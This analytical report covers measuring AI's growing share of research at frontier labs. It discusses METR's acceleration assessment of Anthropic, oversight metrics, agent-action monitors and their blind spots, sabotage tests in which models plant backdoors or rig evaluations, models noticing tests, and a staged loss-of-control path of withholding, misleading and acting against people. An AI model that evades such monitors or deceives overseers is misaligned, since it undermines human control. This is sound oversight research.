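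The evidence for acceleration also comes from few models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and no other change in pace. METR's graph includes unreleased models, which rule out that pattern. But dprkay infers from matching dates that two of these, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, are variants of models that Anthropic released. If so, they add less independent evidence than two new models would. dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted the graph quite well. The jump still counts as progress, but it may not recur, so a forecast based on this lower slope would be less alarming.

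METR's baseline also introduces an error in the opposite direction, because the last part of it covers 2025, when Anthropic's engineers were already merging more code with AI's help. If AI had raised the average pace of that period by 10%, the recent pace would be about 2.1 times the pace without AI instead of 1.9, so even a small error is enough to move Anthropic across the threshold.

The public evidence for an acceleration is fairly strong, though the evidence about its cause is much weaker. METR's judgement of the cause deserves some trust because METR took no payment, had criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and found more acceleration than it had expected. But that judgement rests on evidence that readers can't examine and that Anthropic's own researchers found ambiguous.

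### The replacement trigger didn't move

None of the findings of 2026 depended on AI being able to replace Anthropic's research staff. When METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, it rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, according to *Section 2*. Claude Opus 4.6 had rediscovered two. But Mythos Preview was poor at judging which ideas were good and at testing hypotheses, and drew overconfident conclusions. A model with those weaknesses can do an enormous amount of research under direction but can't replace the people directing it.

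The gap between the two triggers could be long. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on its own automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. On that timeline, a company with only a replacement trigger would meet its threshold more than a year after its progress doubled.

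### How late, and how much outsiders contributed

If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on 15 July, its November finding came about four months late. At twice the old pace, those four months brought as much progress as eight months had before. The acceleration had begun around October 2025, at least nine months before the earliest crossing date METR considers plausible. Anthropic couldn't have recognised the acceleration at once, since a change of pace takes several models to show up. Still, AI had taken over a great deal of research before anyone reported that the threshold might have been met.

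The delay probably did limited harm this time. METR judged that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, and an outside review, one of the main consequences of crossing the threshold, was already under way. If crossing the threshold had required much stronger security or a pause, the four-month delay would have mattered a good deal more.

Anthropic might well have reached its November finding without METR. Its private estimate was close to two in August, its published estimates were rising, and it warned investors in the same week that METR reported. Without any internal data, nostalgebraist could also see the break of late 2025 in the public index.

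Outside access did more to expand what the public could learn. Unreleased models' scores made it much harder to dismiss the acceleration as one good release. Brinsa considers the date on which a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees a particularly useful record. That date places a model the company never releases on the same timeline as the public ones, and shows when it could have started helping to build its successor. METR's reading of the private Risk Report revealed how close the August judgement had been, and its companion review made 15 July a plausible date for the crossing.

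All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. The company chose to invite METR, could refuse requests and decided what METR could publish. Another team could redraw the graph, as dprkay did, but it couldn't repeat the judgement that AI was causing the acceleration, which is the part of the assessment that matters most for piecemeal automation.

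## Proposals for signals that come before a threshold is met

AI's share of research work can rise a long way before progress speeds up, so a company that tracks this share can get an earlier warning than a threshold based on faster progress would give. Several groups have proposed metrics, most of them practical to measure, but few of the groups specify the level at which a company must act.

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, the fullest list of such signals. They found that existing tests show AI getting better at software engineering but don't measure how much this speeds up research. They also found little data on how automation affects companies, such as whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, or how often its mistakes get past human reviewers.

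Many of the metrics concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because AI produces more work for people to check, and researchers who no longer write code can lose the detailed knowledge they need to check it. The gap could widen at a company without meeting a replacement trigger or an acceleration trigger.

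### Tasks delegated to AI

Developers already publish many tests of research skills. Chan and colleagues want more of them to cover choosing ideas and doing safety research. They also propose trials that compare AI alone, people alone, and people working with AI on the same tasks. These trials can show whether the people still add anything. If AI does just as well without a human supervisor, either the work needs no supervision or the supervisor isn't catching its mistakes.

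One proposal is to survey staff on how many hours AI saves them on each kind of task, and to compare the answers from safety teams with those from the teams that train models. Surveys can miss tasks that researchers no longer think of as part of their job.

One proposed signal is how researchers spend their time. Software, probably with AI's help, would classify what they do on their screens, such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI or reviewing its output. If researchers shifted from doing research to directing and checking AI, that would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking that happens away from the screen, and staff may object to the surveillance. Even so, this is the metric best suited to detecting piecemeal automation, because it shows which tasks people have stopped doing.

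Chan and colleagues also want companies to survey staff whenever they make a high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. Staff would report whether AI supplied the options, did the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The paper rates this metric's feasibility as low to moderate, yet lists it among the easiest ways to start tracking oversight. The main difficulty is agreeing on which decisions count, which a company has to do only once. Task tests reveal little about this kind of delegation, which bears directly on whether AI is shaping its successors.

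### Human oversight

A permission list sets out what AI may do, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and whose approval it needs. Companies have to make these decisions anyway, so writing them down takes little extra work. The list can't show whether the approver reviewed an action properly.

In sabotage tests, testers instruct an AI to ruin an experiment, plant a backdoor or manipulate evaluation results in a copy of the company's systems, then measure how often the company's monitoring catches it. These tests don't show whether a model would try this unprompted. Misalignment evaluations are meant to check for that, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chan and colleagues therefore also propose that companies count real incidents in which AI tried to subvert research, though they warn that the count will miss any attempt that goes undetected.

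Their remaining oversight metric is a retrospective review of a random sample of AI's code, analyses and training logs. The company records how many had defects, who had reviewed them and when the defects came to light. If serious defects turn up much more often in work that no person read, the company has direct evidence that it is delegating faster than it can check. The review is easier for code than for scientific conclusions, where researchers may disagree about what counts as a defect or discover it only much later.

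Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to IT之家's Chinese news report on it, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), one system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent, or about one in 2,000. That could be plenty if the automated checks are good, but the low blocking rate can't show whether they are, because well-behaved agents and a monitor that misses things would both produce it. Sabotage tests could help tell the two apart.

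### Spending on people and computing power

A company could also look for signs of automation in its staffing and spending. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the number and seniority of researchers on each team, the distribution of their performance, the share of research spending that goes to computing power, and how the company uses it.

Headcount is a poor early signal because people can become more valuable while they still do the tasks that AI can't, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before full automation. A widening gap between the best researchers and the rest might show up sooner, if some use AI much better than others.

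The share of spending that goes to computing power is ambiguous too. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on researchers and $200 million on computing power, so computing power is 67% of the total. If it spends another $50 million on running agents, the share rises to 71%. If it instead doubles its computing budget to train bigger models, the share rises to 80% without any automation.

A breakdown of computing power distinguishes these cases, because it shows how much goes to agents working inside the company. At OpenAI, the hundredfold rise in coding models' share of research computing power would have been a very clear signal by July 2026.

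### The pace of results

Only one of the 14 metrics, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given test score, measures progress directly. This fall should speed up if AI is helping researchers find better methods. However, the metric doesn't show whether the best achievable score is rising, and gains may come from better data or larger training runs instead of automation.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, since they measure automation that has already happened. But a company can notice within weeks that researchers have stopped debugging their own code, whereas it takes several models to establish that progress has sped up. A record of delegation can therefore give earlier warning than an acceleration trigger, even if it lags behind automation.

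### Who would collect the figures

Companies would do most of the work, because they hold the records. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and computing power from public sources, and write surveys and time-tracking tools for every company to use. Governments would set up confidential reporting on subversion incidents, computing power, spending and AI's role in major decisions, and might publish only industry totals. METR has likewise advised the US government to measure how far leading developers have automated their research.

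Chan and colleagues rate each metric for feasibility and for how sensitive the information would be:

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skills | High | Low |
| Trials comparing AI, people and both together | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | High | Low |
| Researchers' use of time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
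| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Sabotage tests of oversight | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment evaluations | High | Low to moderate |
| Subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Retrospectives on defects | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Uses of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
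| Computing power's share of spending | High | Moderate |
| Efficiency of computing power | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |

Time records look like the best trade-off among these signals because they are informative about delegation, reasonably practical, and not especially sensitive if the company publishes only broad categories.

### Routine development or recursive self-improvement

Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

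The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then using the improved version to make further improvements. By that definition, fixing bugs in an office dashboard is routine work, however many hours it saves, and so is speeding up training code if no later model builds on the gain.

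A company could check much of this long before its rate of progress doubled, using records of which changes AI made to the training process and when researchers began using the resulting model. Whether that model is "meaningfully more capable" is harder to check. Leading developers already use models to help build successors that then help with research, so the size of the gain has to distinguish routine work from recursive self-improvement. The gain is about as hard to measure as AI's contribution to an acceleration trigger.

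The institute expects recursive self-improvement to come through many compounding improvements to models, tools and the systems that connect agents, rather than a single breakthrough. That favours assessing a model together with its tools and the systems around it. A model that can start training runs and direct hundreds of agents needs stronger safeguards than the same model answering questions in a code editor. But the institute reports no consensus on which signals should prompt closer monitoring or a pause.

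The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* makes a related suggestion about loss of control. It describes a model that first withholds information, then misleads people, then acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. The institute borrows the idea of "indications and warning", which means watching for the early steps instead of waiting for an unmistakable disaster. A log of subversion incidents would serve the same purpose in AI research.

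### Testing what people understand

Some proposals for earlier thresholds still depend on what AI can do. Examples are the two-month time horizon suggested on LessWrong and a tracked level for research modelled on the ones Google DeepMind already has. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes examining the staff instead.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment, and question the staff responsible for it. The staff must explain it without AI's help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Together they must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and how they did the work. They must also know the findings well, but they don't have to explain a model's inner workings any better than the rest of the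 field can. If they fail, they must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until they can explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release models.

Unlike Chan and colleagues' metrics, this proposal includes a fixed consequence. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has specified what level of its automation metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research also doesn't show how much people understand, since a supervisor can approve work without understanding it.

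Auditing a random sample of projects takes less work than auditing all of them. If staff don't understand 10% of the company's projects, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of those projects. If the figure is 2%, the chance falls to 33%, so audits are better at finding a widespread loss of understanding than an isolated one. Audits also can't detect acceleration, because researchers might understand all their work and still be moving dangerously fast.

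### Human approval for changes to the next model

In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) propose confining AI systems that do research to a sealed environment. The systems could affect the outside world only through a gateway, ordinary software that records every action and can stop any of them. Before a project began, people would sort the expected actions into tiers by risk. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. Changes to the next model's training or evaluations would need a written case and human approval, as would creating or promoting a successor.

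One monitoring model from the developer would check every action. A second, from a different company, would have to approve any action that wasn't routine and would report to an outside panel. Any monitor could freeze the work, but only a person on the panel could restart it.

The tiers would apply regardless of how much of the research AI did, so the developer wouldn't have to show that it had crossed a threshold. The gateway would also produce a better record of AI's work than a survey could, though it wouldn't record what people still do. Ginns and colleagues tried the design on five hypothetical incidents and found that it stopped three before they took effect. This is weak evidence, because the designers ran the test themselves and only on paper. The scheme would also require a developer to let a rival's model watch its most secret work.

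### The example laboratory at 50%, 80% and 95%

The worked example shows when these signals would appear. In its laboratory, AI completes an hour's work in three minutes. Suppose researchers spend all three minutes instructing the AI and checking the result.

| | 50% delegated | 80% delegated | 95% delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's hours on a project that used to take 100 | 52.5 | 24 | 9.75 |
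| Share of those hours spent directing and checking AI | 5% | 17% | 49% |
| AI's output per researcher each week, in hours of human work | 38 | 133 | 390 |
| Progress compared with the baseline | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |

Nobody has published trigger points for these measures, so the actions below are only one reasonable way to use them.

At 50% automation, the laboratory falls just short of OpenAI's High threshold, and progress is too close to normal to attract attention. Time records would clearly show that the hours spent on comparable projects had nearly halved. The share of time researchers spend directing AI would not make the change clear because it is still only 5%, though it would be 17% if directing and checking took 12 minutes for each hour of automated work. The laboratory should therefore track hours per project as well as how researchers divide their day.

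A sensible response at this point would require little of the laboratory. It could run a trial of work without AI while its researchers are still willing to take part, write its permission list, and commit to actions at later stages. It should also start on any security that takes a long time to build. If delegation grows by four percentage points a month, as in the earlier example, the laboratory reaches 80% in seven and a half months and 95% less than four months after that.

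At 80%, the laboratory has passed High, and it has also passed Google DeepMind's acceleration level if "substantially" means 1.5 times. Its spending on computing power for agents should be clearly visible. Each week, each researcher is responsible for AI output that would have taken a person more than three weeks to produce. If the proportion of work with hidden defects stays the same, the laboratory produces about four times as many defects a month as before, so it should report the number of defects as well as the rate. This would be a good time to begin comprehension audits and sabotage tests, require human approval for changes to training and evaluations, and give an outside assessor access to the records.

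Under the worked example's assumptions, progress has just doubled at 95% automation. If automation had arrived gradually, progress might still be well short of doubling. The tasks people keep are likely to be choosing questions and deciding what to train, so permission lists and the survey on major decisions are now the laboratory's best evidence of what it is handing over. Each researcher has about 20 hours a week to direct and check work that would have taken a person nearly ten weeks, and few researchers could explain all of that work to an auditor.

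The laboratory might then have to slow down until its staff could do so. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Lifland and others that would fit this stage. It would cap the computing power used for capabilities research and require a delay before a new model may work on AI research. Both measures would slow the loop without anyone having to prove that progress had doubled.

### Objections and replies

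A company that has to act when a metric rises has a reason to keep it low. It could have someone click "approve" on work that AI did alone, which would move the work from level 5 to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one complained more broadly that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Using several metrics makes cheating harder. For example, if a researcher approves 500 changes in a day but logs only 20 minutes of reviewing, each approval took 2.4 seconds on average, which is too short for a real review. Mild consequences at the early stages would also give companies less reason to cheat.

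Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, as Anthropic's redactions from the November assessment showed. METR partly addressed this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing. Industry totals would protect companies less than they appear to, because with only three companies in the total, each could subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. But broad figures on how researchers spend their time would give rivals little useful information, and Anthropic has already published some data on how it divides its computing power.

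People may also learn to ignore an alarm that goes off years before anything bad happens. This is likely if they don't have to do anything in response, and much less likely if the company has committed in advance to a specific, modest action. Choosing a different measure can also help. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. In the example laboratory, the steps from 45% to 50% and from 95% to 100% look the same on a graph of delegation. Tracking the percentage change in researchers' hours per project would show the difference, since the first step cuts those hours by 8% and the second by almost half.

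The objection that delegation alone carries little risk is largely correct. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) says that the threshold of self-improvement isn't dangerous by itself, and that the fear is of rogue agents combined with a lack of human control. A company that delegates 80% of its work under good supervision could be safer than one that delegates only 30% but includes the safety tests of its next model in that share. This is a good argument against halting development at a fixed percentage, but a weaker one against measuring delegation, because a company can't tell whether it supervises delegated work well without knowing what it has delegated. A rising share of delegated work is best treated as a reason to look at permissions, defects and understanding.

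Finally, a developer's own figures need checking, and they could be biased in either direction. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will understate automation to avoid government intervention, but a company that is selling shares might prefer to overstate it. Anthropic's 26% also depends on its own models. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff had done them, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. People could check the grading with fairly little work. If every task counted equally, regrading a random 400 would be enough to estimate the share to within about four percentage points, apart from any mistakes by the human graders.

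An outside assessor helps only if the public trusts it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and notes that METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared shortly before the company's stock market debut. METR took no payment for that work but needed Anthropic's permission, as any assessor invited by the company would. METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so repeated outside checks are feasible.

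Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams, to monitor measures such as the share of research that AI leads. Using several organisations makes it harder for one friendly assessor to shape the result, though Anthropic would still decide whom to admit. Ginns and colleagues propose an outside panel that could report to a government body without going through the company's board, but governments would first have to create that body.
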